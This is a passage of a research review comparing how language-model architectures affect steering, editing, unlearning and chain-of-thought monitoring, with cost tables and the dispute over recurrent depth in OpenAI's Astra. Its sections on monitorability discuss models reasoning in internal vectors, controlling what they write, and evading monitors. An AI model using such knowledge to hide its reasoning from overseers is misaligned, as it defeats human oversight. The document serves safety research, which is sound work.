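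The threshold in the table keeps the installed unit inactive on weak matches. This is enough for GELU, partly because GELU is slightly negative just below zero, which makes the new answer slightly less likely where it doesn't belong. Even with both repairs, fewer than half as many associations can be added to the sigmoid and softplus models as to the ordinary model with the threshold alone. A developer who mainly wants to strengthen or weaken existing behaviour would prefer the new activations, while one who wants to add facts would prefer GELU.

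The new functions had little effect on performance. Perplexity stayed close to the baseline's range, though the LAMBADA score may have dropped by about one percentage point. ReLU, which sets all negative inputs to zero, also made units easier to read but raised perplexity by about 10 percent. The redesigned models also pass attention's values through a sigmoid, so they differ from the baseline in two ways. The sigmoid made editing harder, and Oskin could not install an association in these models' attention channels at any strength, while 10 percent of such attempts worked in the baseline.

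### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI addressed superposition more directly. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

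They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head then copies that second value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

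Such circuits support some interventions. The model could still do a task when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, and it did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. But these tests don't show that deleting a circuit would spare other abilities. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which serve something else or nothing important. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 connections, and parts left out of the description add 1,217 more.

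The bracket circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a wrong answer. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. It also warns that an explanation based on one kind of text may be incomplete, because a weight can take part in many circuits.

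Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They also had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

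### Backpacks: editing a word's contribution

A different strategy leaves the inner layers opaque and makes the final step of the computation easy to inspect. In a Backpack, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, introduced, each word in the vocabulary has several fixed sense vectors, usually 16. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

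$$o_i = \sum_j\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$. An ordinary transformer computes the nonnegative weights $\alpha$ from the text. Multiplying $o_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives the logits, so each sense vector contributes to them in the same direction in every context, and only the amount varies.

To change who makes the MacBook, Hewitt and colleagues remove the "Apple" direction from every sense vector of "MacBook" and replace it with the "HP" direction. With $c$ for a sense vector and $e_A$ and $e_H$ for the vectors that score "Apple" and "HP", the new sense vector is

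$$\tilde c = c - \frac{c\cdot e_A}{\lVert e_A\rVert^2}\,e_A + \frac{c\cdot e_A}{\lVert e_H\rVert^2}\,e_H.$$

If $e_A$ and $e_H$ are perpendicular, "HP" gains exactly the score that "Apple" loses. For example, let "Apple", "HP" and "laptop" have the scoring vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and let "MacBook" have two senses, $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,0,2)$. The edit turns the first sense into $(0,2,1)$ and leaves the second unchanged, because the second adds nothing to the score for "Apple". The table shows how much "MacBook" adds to each score in two contexts. The model gives the senses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in a sentence about the manufacturer, and 0.1 and 0.7 in a sentence about the screen.

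| Context | Version | "Apple" | "HP" | "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Before | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Manufacturer | After | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Screen | Before | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Screen | After | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The edit has a large effect only where the model would have used the old association. It also can't change the weights, because the transformer that computes them doesn't take the sense vectors as input. In a standard transformer, by contrast, a change may affect every later layer.

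The same separation limits what the edit can do. A text that mentions HP but not the MacBook contains none of the edited vectors, so the model still wouldn't name the MacBook as an HP product. The edit also doesn't update other facts to match the change. The scores of "Cupertino" and "Palo Alto", where the two companies have had their headquarters, would change only to the extent that their vectors resemble those of "Apple" and "HP". Hewitt and colleagues presented the MacBook edit as a proof of concept and showed sample texts rather than a success rate.

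They did measure the effect of an intervention on gender bias. For many professions, sense 10 carried a preference for "he" or "she". The researchers divided the more likely pronoun's probability by the other's and averaged this ratio over prompts, so 1 would mean no bias. Removing sense 10 from the profession words lowered the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing how much to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In a comparable transformer, removing a gender direction from the word embeddings lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. This is a fairly weak baseline, because later layers can restore the bias, and steering those layers might have worked better.

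The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, of which 124 million were in the transformer that computes the weights. The sense vectors made it 37 percent larger than an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, whose perplexity it matched. It did better than that transformer on LAMBADA but scored 76.3 percent on a test of English grammar, compared with the transformer's 81.9 percent, and it took longer to train.

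### Steerling and labelled concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, extends the concept bottleneck idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in several masked tokens at a time instead of always writing the next one. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a module between the transformer and the unembedding matrix that splits the final state $h$ into three parts:

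$$h = \sum_i k_iK_i + \sum_j u_jU_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, each with an activation $k_i$ and a learned vector $K_i$. The second covers concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit splits exactly into contributions from these parts. Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and randomly drops $\varepsilon$ so that predictions don't depend on it too much.

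This exact split covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active, and the split doesn't explain how. In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions to the logits, but this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the share a person could read by name is smaller.

To steer toward a concept, Guide Labs adds its vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onward. The model learns this vector during training, so nobody has to extract it from examples as in ordinary steering. To suppress a concept, the company subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of the words the concept promotes. Simply subtracting the concept's contribution would raise the scores of words whose vectors point the opposite way. In one case, subtracting a publishing concept's contribution boosted unrelated tokens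 such as "problem" and "breakpoint".

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports that users can add, remove and combine concepts while the model runs. According to Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), one can trace a harmful answer, such as instructions for an explosive device, to the concepts behind it and then suppress those concepts. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not unlearning, and the knowledge returns when the user turns suppression off.

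A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to look interpretable could produce concept labels that have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear split partly addresses this, since an active concept changes the logits by a known amount. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right, because a concept's activation can also carry other information. Guide Labs calls this leakage and tries to limit it by sometimes replacing the predicted activations with the correct ones during training. When a language model rated how well concepts matched the words they promote, the average was 3.77 out of 5.

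The module makes up about 4 percent of Steerling's parameters. Developers also need concept labels for the training text. Guide Labs produced these by running a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens. By a rough estimate, this took 2 percent as much compute as training Steerling, not counting the work of building the list of concepts. On benchmarks, Steerling scored within about 10 percent of the average of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

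Guide Labs concludes that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. The company based this on models trained with and without the module, but the largest of these runs used less than 0.5% of Steerling's compute. Steerling's loss was 0.11 nats higher than predicted from those runs. Guide Labs compared the models only on loss and four measures of interpretability, so the results don't show whether the module makes steering more effective.

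### Shared memories and the consequences of an edit

Expert routing scatters knowledge in ways that developers don't control. With gradient routing, they can choose in advance where the model stores knowledge of a subject, for example by having text about it update only a reserved part of the network that they can delete later. Another approach is to give the model a separate memory for facts, which should make them easier to edit as well as remove.

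A successful edit should also change the conclusions that depend on the edited fact. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested this on invented facts, with questions that required combining two of them. Niu compared four small models, each with the equivalent of 12 layers. One was an ordinary transformer, and another was a looped transformer, which runs the same three layers four times. The other two added to these designs a shared memory of 128 small experts, which the model uses three times while computing an answer.

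Niu then changed single facts with ROME-style edits and, among the edits that worked, counted how often the answers to questions that depend on two facts changed correctly.

| Model | Training runs that learned to combine facts in new ways | Edits that reached the conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 5 | 0–3 |
| Looped | 5 of 5 | 4–30 |
| Ordinary with memory | 5 of 5 | 71–96 |
| Looped with memory | 5 of 5 | 78–92 |

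With the memory, the looped model looks up the facts in sequence, first the Space Needle's city and then that city's country. Both lookups use the same store, so a fact has one main location whether the model needs it first or second. After the edit, the first lookup returns Paris, and the second returns France without any further edit. An ordinary transformer may have memorized the Space Needle's country as a separate fact, which the edit does not change.

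The ordinary model never learned to combine facts in general, so it isn't a fair test of editing. The looped model is a better comparison because it did learn to combine them. Direct edits to it always worked, but few changed the conclusions that depend on the edited fact. Reusing the same layers is evidently not enough. The model also seems to need a distinct place where an edit can change a fact and from which later steps read it again. However, Niu had to edit different kinds of weights in models with and without a memory, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

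The memory did not isolate facts completely. In the looped model, an edit changed about 1.5 percent of unrelated facts but 5 to 50 percent of those stored in the same expert. Deletion could also be incomplete. When Niu switched off the memory's output, the model still recalled a third of the facts, so other layers had stored some of them too. Zeroing the experts' weights instead left only 2 percent, so the amount left depends on how one disables the memory.

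Deleting only a quarter of the experts' weights left recall of single facts almost perfect but lowered accuracy on new two-fact questions from 81 to 52 percent. A test of single facts would have missed this loss, so evaluations of partial memory removal should also include questions that require combining facts.

The memory adds parameters and lookups. When Niu matched the models' sizes at about 87 million parameters, the model with a memory but no loop needed about 449,000 training steps to start combining facts, compared with 146,000 for the model with only a loop and 166,000 for the model with both. These experiments used an artificial setting with about 40,000 simple facts. Facts in natural text overlap and appear in many wordings, so each may not be stored as neatly in one location.

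### Adapting a model that already exists

All of these designs require training a new model. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 showed that an ordinary model can be converted with little compute, but that conversion only simplifies attribution. Gao and colleagues tried to bring the benefits of sparsity to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, leaving the dense model unchanged. At each step of the computation, a pair of learned maps, called a bridge, translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

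Researchers can then find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into a steering vector for the dense model. In a four-layer model, changing the unit that tracks the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a unit that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two cases show that the translation can work, but not that it works better than an ordinary steering vector made from contrasting examples, which needs no second model.

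Better editing methods may narrow the gap without any conversion. In Oskin's ordinary GELU model, adding a threshold tripled the success rate of new associations without any training. He also built models whose units test for two patterns at once, writing one vector if both match and another if only the first does. These models had little or no advantage over the ordinary one in a test of conditional edits, though their design seems suited to them. The edit, which promotes an answer at one word only if another word occurred shortly before, worked in 31 of 90 attempts. An equivalent edit in the ordinary model worked in 28 of 90 and distinguished the two conditions more sharply.

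### Costs and evidence

The table separates what developers pay once, in training, from what they pay every time the model runs.

| Design | Largest test | Training cost | Run-time cost | Evidence on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | Less than 1% slower, similar loss | One softmax and one LayerNorm more per layer | None, only readability |
| Order-preserving activations | GPT-2 Small size | Similar perplexity, perhaps one point of accuracy | About the same | Promoting tokens works better, installing associations works worse |
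| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Disabling a small circuit stops a narrow behaviour |
| Backpack | 170 million parameters | 37% more parameters, slower training | Stored sense vectors and a weighted sum | Larger reduction in gender bias, sample fact edits |
| Steerling | 8 billion parameters | Module with 4% of parameters, concept labels for the training text | The same module | Steering works, but its advantage is unmeasured |
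| Shared memory | 12 layers, invented facts | Extra parameters, and more steps than a loop of equal size | Three memory lookups | Edits reach conclusions far more often |
| Sparse model with bridges | 4 layers | A second, sparse model | The sparse model, to produce steering vectors | Two steering examples |

The evidence that a design makes interventions easier is strongest for order-preserving activations and shared memories. Researchers tested both by applying similar edits to closely related models trained on the same data, repeating the training with several seeds and measuring side effects. Each result covers only certain kinds of edit, and order-preserving activations make another kind harder. The Backpack results also suggest easier interventions, but the gender bias result depends on a weak comparison and the result for facts depends on a few samples.

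The evidence for SoLU and weight-sparse transformers mainly concerns interpretability. Steerling is harder to classify because it can clearly be steered, but so can ordinary models. SoLU and Steerling are the two designs tested at a billion parameters or more, and neither has a matched comparison of interventions. The designs that have one are still roughly the size of GPT-2 Small.

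## Should developers weigh ease of intervention when choosing an architecture?

Mixture-of-experts layers and multiple residual streams make some interventions harder or less predictable, and parallel layers may too. Developers use these designs because they save compute or improve quality. Whether a developer should give up some of that benefit depends on how much it is worth and how much easier intervention would become.

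### The price of refusing a mainstream design

The clearest figures on multiple residual streams come from *xHC* (2026), a technical report from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and other institutions. They trained models of several sizes and estimated how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. A single-stream model needed 1.50 times as much as their own design, and a model with four mHC streams needed 1.19 times as much. Dividing the two gives 1.26, so a developer who chooses a single stream over mHC would need about 26 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

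Part of that advantage disappears because a wider state takes longer to move through memory. According to Raschka, DeepSeek's optimized implementation of mHC adds 6.7 percent to training time. A developer who pays for hardware by the hour would therefore spend roughly 18 percent more without mHC (1.26 / 1.067 ≈ 1.18).

Intervening may become harder as the designs improve. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, going from 4 to 16 mHC streams lowered the loss by only 0.006 and added 32 percent to the training compute. The xHC design also has 16 streams, but each module updates only four of them, some fixed and some chosen by a router. With xHC, the same increase lowered the loss by 0.012 and added only 4 percent to the compute. But a steering vector could change which streams the next module updates, which would bring routing shifts into the residual stream itself.

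The compute that parallel layers save is harder to estimate. Google reported in 2022 that they made its PaLM models train about 15 percent faster, so the same run could take up to 15 percent longer without them. But reaching the same quality without them could take no extra time. In the matched runs from the Ladder-Residual study, the sequential model with 3.5 billion parameters had a loss 0.033 nats lower than the parallel one. In the xHC experiments, a gap of 0.041 nats went with a 1.5-fold difference in compute. By that rough comparison, the sequential model's lower loss more than makes up for its slower training. Cohere, however, found that parallel layers performed as well as sequential ones.

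MoE saves the most compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so a dense model of the same total size would need about ten times as much compute per token. A dense model of equal quality would be smaller, so the saving at equal quality is less than tenfold. The table assumes it is twofold and shows the extra cost for a hypothetical developer who would spend $100 million on training with the design in question.

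| Design refused | Extra cost at equal quality | Extra spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel layers | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15 |
| Four streams (mHC) | About 18% | 18 |
| Sixteen streams (xHC) | Up to 50% | Up to 50 |
| Mixture of experts | 100% (assumed) | 100 |

If the savings from parallel layers, mHC and MoE are independent, giving up all three would multiply the training cost by up to 2.7. A dense model also costs more than an MoE model every time it runs, and if the model is widely used, the extra running cost could soon exceed the extra training cost.

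Other choices have very small drawbacks. Separate input and output embeddings add less than 5 percent to the parameter count of a model with a few billion parameters, and at GPT-2 scale, an activation function that preserves the order of its inputs hardly affects perplexity. Developers could base such choices on ease of intervention without giving up much. Weight-sparse transformers, however, require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

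### The case for weighing it

A developer can add a filter, retrain a probe or replace a steering vector within days of finding a problem, but the architecture is largely fixed once training ends. The few successful conversions have been limited. Researchers removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 with little compute, but Ladder-Residual converted only the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B.

Suppose the $100 million model has dangerous knowledge that no unlearning method removes, and the only remedy is to train a replacement for another $100 million. Spending $18 million to avoid multiple streams would then pay off if it lowered the chance of such a failure by about 18 percentage points. No experiment has shown an effect nearly that large. If the failure would cost $1 billion, including harm to other people, a reduction of 1.8 points would be enough. The case for spending the money therefore depends much more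 on how bad an unrepairable model would be than on the price of training.

Tools also arrive later than the designs they have to work on, and in the meantime people rely on models that nobody has shown how to repair. DeepSeek's researchers shared the mHC paper on December 31, 2025, and the company then used the design in DeepSeek V4. Almost a year later, steering, editing and unlearning still appear to be untested in such models.

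In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) find little sign that developers have invested as much in architectures that are easy to monitor as in reading models' written reasoning or studying finished networks. They argue that this neglect makes work on such architectures unusually promising, since a moderate investment might achieve a lot.

The proposed model has three stages. The first is much like an ordinary MoE transformer, except that some of its experts have labels such as long-term planning, deception or evading detection. A router then sends each token to one or more larger modules, each several layers deep. One module handles general work, and others specialise in dangerous subjects such as virology or cyberattacks. The final stage turns the modules' outputs into a prediction. During training, labels on the text determine which experts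 and modules it passes through, and gradient routing or similar methods limit what the other experts and modules learn from it.

A monitor would then track which modules run. The virology module might run alone when a student asks a question, but it would rarely run together with the planning and deception modules in harmless use, so the monitor could respond to that combination by disabling the virology module. Watts and Sokol expect this signal to be hard to fake, because a model that avoids the module also loses the ability stored in it.

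The proposal depends on keeping each ability inside its module. If the general module also learns some virology, an inactive virology module is no evidence that the model isn't using knowledge of viruses. This is a concern because, in ordinary MoE models, how often an expert runs is an uncertain guide to what it stores. Forced routing from the start of training might keep abilities better separated. Watts and Sokol would exempt the earliest and latest layers, which often handle syntax. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that paths through the middle layers are the most informative about meaning. Watts and Sokol expect the loss of capability to be tolerable, but they haven't run the experiments they describe.

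### A precedent: keeping the chain of thought readable

Developers have already debated whether a different safety property, readable reasoning, should influence the choice of architecture. Many models work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a text called a chain of thought. Companies use other models to check these texts for signs of misbehaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning developers can read. While a standard transformer processes a token, information moves only upward through the layers. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Any chain of reasoning with more steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore go through the text. A model that feeds its internal vectors back into itself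 could reason at length without writing anything.

The paper asks developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to consider the results when they decide what to train or release. For example, a developer might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored, and then document the decision in the system card, the safety report published with a model. The roughly 40 signatories included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all speaking for themselves. They did not ask for a ban, and they warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form might rule out better safety methods.

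A test of this advice came in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its Astra model. Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times before producing a token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a way to save compute that also leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, wrote in a post that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

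Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He and his colleagues said they had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might adopt the method and take it further.

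In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did lower perplexity in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. These findings give some support to both sides of the Astra dispute. Architecture matters, but refusing recurrent depth would only slow the decline in monitorability, because almost anything that makes a base model better at prediction has a similar effect.

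This makes internal access more valuable. Anyone can read a chain of thought without touching the activations, but as the text becomes less informative, overseers have to depend more on probes, patching and steering. A design that makes the text less informative and these tools less effective deserves extra scrutiny, and recurrent depth might be one. An edit to layers that run several times acts on every pass, and in Niu's looped model few edits carried through to the conclusions that depended on them.

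### Arguments against, and the replies

One objection is that researchers can adapt their methods to new architectures. RARE and MoEEdit adapted steering and editing to expert routing within a few years of the design's spread. Training can also restore some of the lost readability of models' reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) added an objective that rewards chains of thought from which a monitor can predict the model's behaviour. This improved monitoring in models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, as well as in others. If researchers can restore access afterward, developers have less reason to sacrifice other benefits for it when choosing an architecture.

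But the fixes so far are partial. RARE still changes most neighbouring facts, and MoEEdit often fails on rephrased questions in GPT-OSS-20B. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well its gains survive further training or deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought. And if a company keeps its architecture secret, only its own staff can adapt methods to it.

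Competition is a stronger objection. A company that gives up 18 percent of its compute efficiency will have either a weaker model or higher costs than its rivals. Those rivals may then set the standard with a design that is harder to change, in which case the company's restraint would have little effect beyond its own models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes the same pressure toward reasoning in internal vectors, which could make models much more efficient and capable.

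Ease of intervention can also save money. Watts and Sokol note that using a language model to read chains of thought can add up to 20 percent to the cost of running a model. If a company spends $100 million a year on running its model and another $20 million on monitoring it, an architecture that made monitoring almost free would let it break even with a model that was 20 percent more expensive to run. No existing design is known to offer that trade, so the argument supports looking for one rather than accepting a loss now. Competitors would need a shared rule for costs that bring no such return. As a modest start, *Transparency Disclosures* suggests giving qualified outsiders access to architecture specifications so they can check whether a model can reason outside its chain of thought.

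Sceptics can also point out that the evidence for architectural effects is thin. Most comparisons between model families involve differences in training data as well as design, and most matched experiments use models about the size of GPT-2. Spending millions on an unmeasured benefit would be hard to defend. But thin evidence doesn't show that the effects are small, and some matched experiments found large ones, such as the gain from Niu's shared memory. It would be sensible to measure the effects before the next expensive choice of architecture.

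Finally, a model that is easier to modify is also easier to modify for people who want to remove the safeguards from open weights.

### Are ordinary networks readable enough?

If standard networks are already easy to understand, there is little need for special architectures to make them so. Cammarata (2026) makes this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, drawing on months of work on image and language models at the interpretability company Goodfire. He counts strong positive and strong negative activations of a neuron separately, because they may mean different things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He says the exact numbers depend on how one defines a single job and how weak an activation one counts.

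A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the selected experts for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

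In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, as one would expect if the layers share a single residual stream.

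The post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. The neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These results weaken the case for redesigning networks just to make neurons readable, which was the purpose of SoLU. They also agree with the earlier result from Arora and colleagues on how sparse neurons are. But individually readable neurons can still form a computation too large to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger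 number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The same post qualifies the result for the MoE model. Tigges and colleagues left its shared expert untouched, and counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept under their procedure from 7.8 percent to about 18. In two other MoE models, expert neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

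Readable neurons also don't make every intervention easy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them relate to the fact in a recognizable way. They also examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Reading the neurons helped them discover this, but it did not produce a method that removes the knowledge.

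According to Cammarata's history of the subject, researchers came to believe that neurons were hopelessly mixed partly because of InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with architectural improvements that the field had since adopted for other reasons, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is one of the largest reported effects of architecture on interpretability, and the changes also improved learning. But the experiment only tested how readable an image model is, so it doesn't show how well a language model would respond to editing.

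It is unclear how far the findings apply to newer designs. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which uses Attention Residuals, but the detailed figures so far come from models with a single stream. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to carry over to the leading companies' models, but regrets that outsiders can't check because those architectures aren't public.

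### Tests, matched models and run-time tools

On present evidence, rejecting MoE to make intervention easier would be hard to justify, because the saving is too large and adapted methods recover part of what is lost. Rejecting mHC or xHC would make sense only for a developer who expects to rely heavily on internal repairs and has evidence that extra streams obstruct them. If two designs cost about the same, ease of intervention is a good reason to prefer one, and a developer can test which is easier to intervene on for a small fraction of the training budget.

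The natural time to test ease of intervention is during architecture trials, when developers train small models that differ in a single choice. The xHC team, for example, trained models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 mHC streams under matched conditions and compared their losses. Developers could also run a short series of intervention tests on such models: steering on held-out concepts, edits at every layer, and unlearning followed by attempts to recover the knowledge. They would compare the results at an equal rise in held-out loss. The tests are inexpensive, since writing 1,000 facts into Qwen3-30B takes one to eight minutes once the target outputs are ready. Repeating the training with different random seeds would cost more. If a trial model costs $100,000, five runs of each of two designs cost $1 million, or 1 percent of the hypothetical budget.

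Google DeepMind has done something close to this with DiffusionGemma, a model that fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that people can't read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) computed the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that never passes through something a person can read. If the vectors count as unreadable, this depth is at most 608,016 steps with 48 revisions, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size, a ratio of 28.6.

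They then restricted the vectors so that each carried specific information about only the eight most probable tokens at its position. Performance on the benchmarks didn't fall, so the model doesn't seem to need whatever else the vectors contain. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3 percent worked equally well. Most of these tokens matched or resembled words in the final text at that position or nearby. If they count as readable, the ratio drops to 1.1. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma's output as with Gemma 4's.

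Engels and colleagues caution that this favourable result depends on the details of the design. DiffusionGemma computes the vectors from its token probabilities, which keeps them close to the embeddings of real tokens, but a different model might pass unreadable information through the same channel. They hope developers will run such tests on each new model. Their study covers transparency and doesn't test steering, editing or unlearning, but it shows, as does OpenAI's November study, that a developer can examine a new architecture and publish the result. Simple versions of such tests take little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes one in which any capable language model, given a fixed prompt, scores how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

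Developers could also release the small models from their trials. They have already paid for the training, so they would only need to document and host the models and accept that competitors might learn from them. A pair that differs only in the number of streams would let outside researchers adapt steering and editing methods before the large model appears, instead of a year afterward. EleutherAI's Pythia series shows how useful such releases can be, since it let Gupta and colleagues measure how self-repair changes with model size. Public pairs that differ in architecture are rarer and tend to differ in other ways too. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 have the same basic transformer, but they generate text differently and had different training. The tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B come close to differing only in architecture, but they were trained on different data.

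Large models also need software that can read and change their activations while they run. A model too big for one processor has its weights and activations split across several, and many research tools can't handle this. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) describe a system that can, which they ran on five dense Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters.

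Desai and colleagues' system saves time by postponing part of the logit lens. As the model generates each token, the system stores only the activation vectors, then multiplies them by the unembedding matrix after the text is finished. For a text of 1,500 tokens and a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, storing the vectors takes about 2 gigabytes for each kind of activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, applying the lens to 500 tokens took 20 seconds, compared with 833 seconds for an older tool that runs the layers again at each step. Desai and colleagues rebuilt the older tool themselves, and the 41-fold speedup is relative to this one inefficient alternative, not the best possible one.

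The same system can add a steering vector to the attention output during generation, without a second run of the model. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and seeking power, stronger vectors shifted the answers steadily in the intended direction. All this ran on a single machine with four graphics cards, so hardware isn't a serious obstacle for models of this size.

Dense models with one residual stream are relatively easy to support, but even for these Desai and colleagues had to make small changes for each family's normalization and module names. For a model with four streams and hundreds of experts, the software would also have to expose each stream, the mixing weights and the router's scores. The model's developer can add these access points most easily, because its engineers have already written the code that divides the model among processors. Guide Labs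 added access points for the concepts in Steerling.
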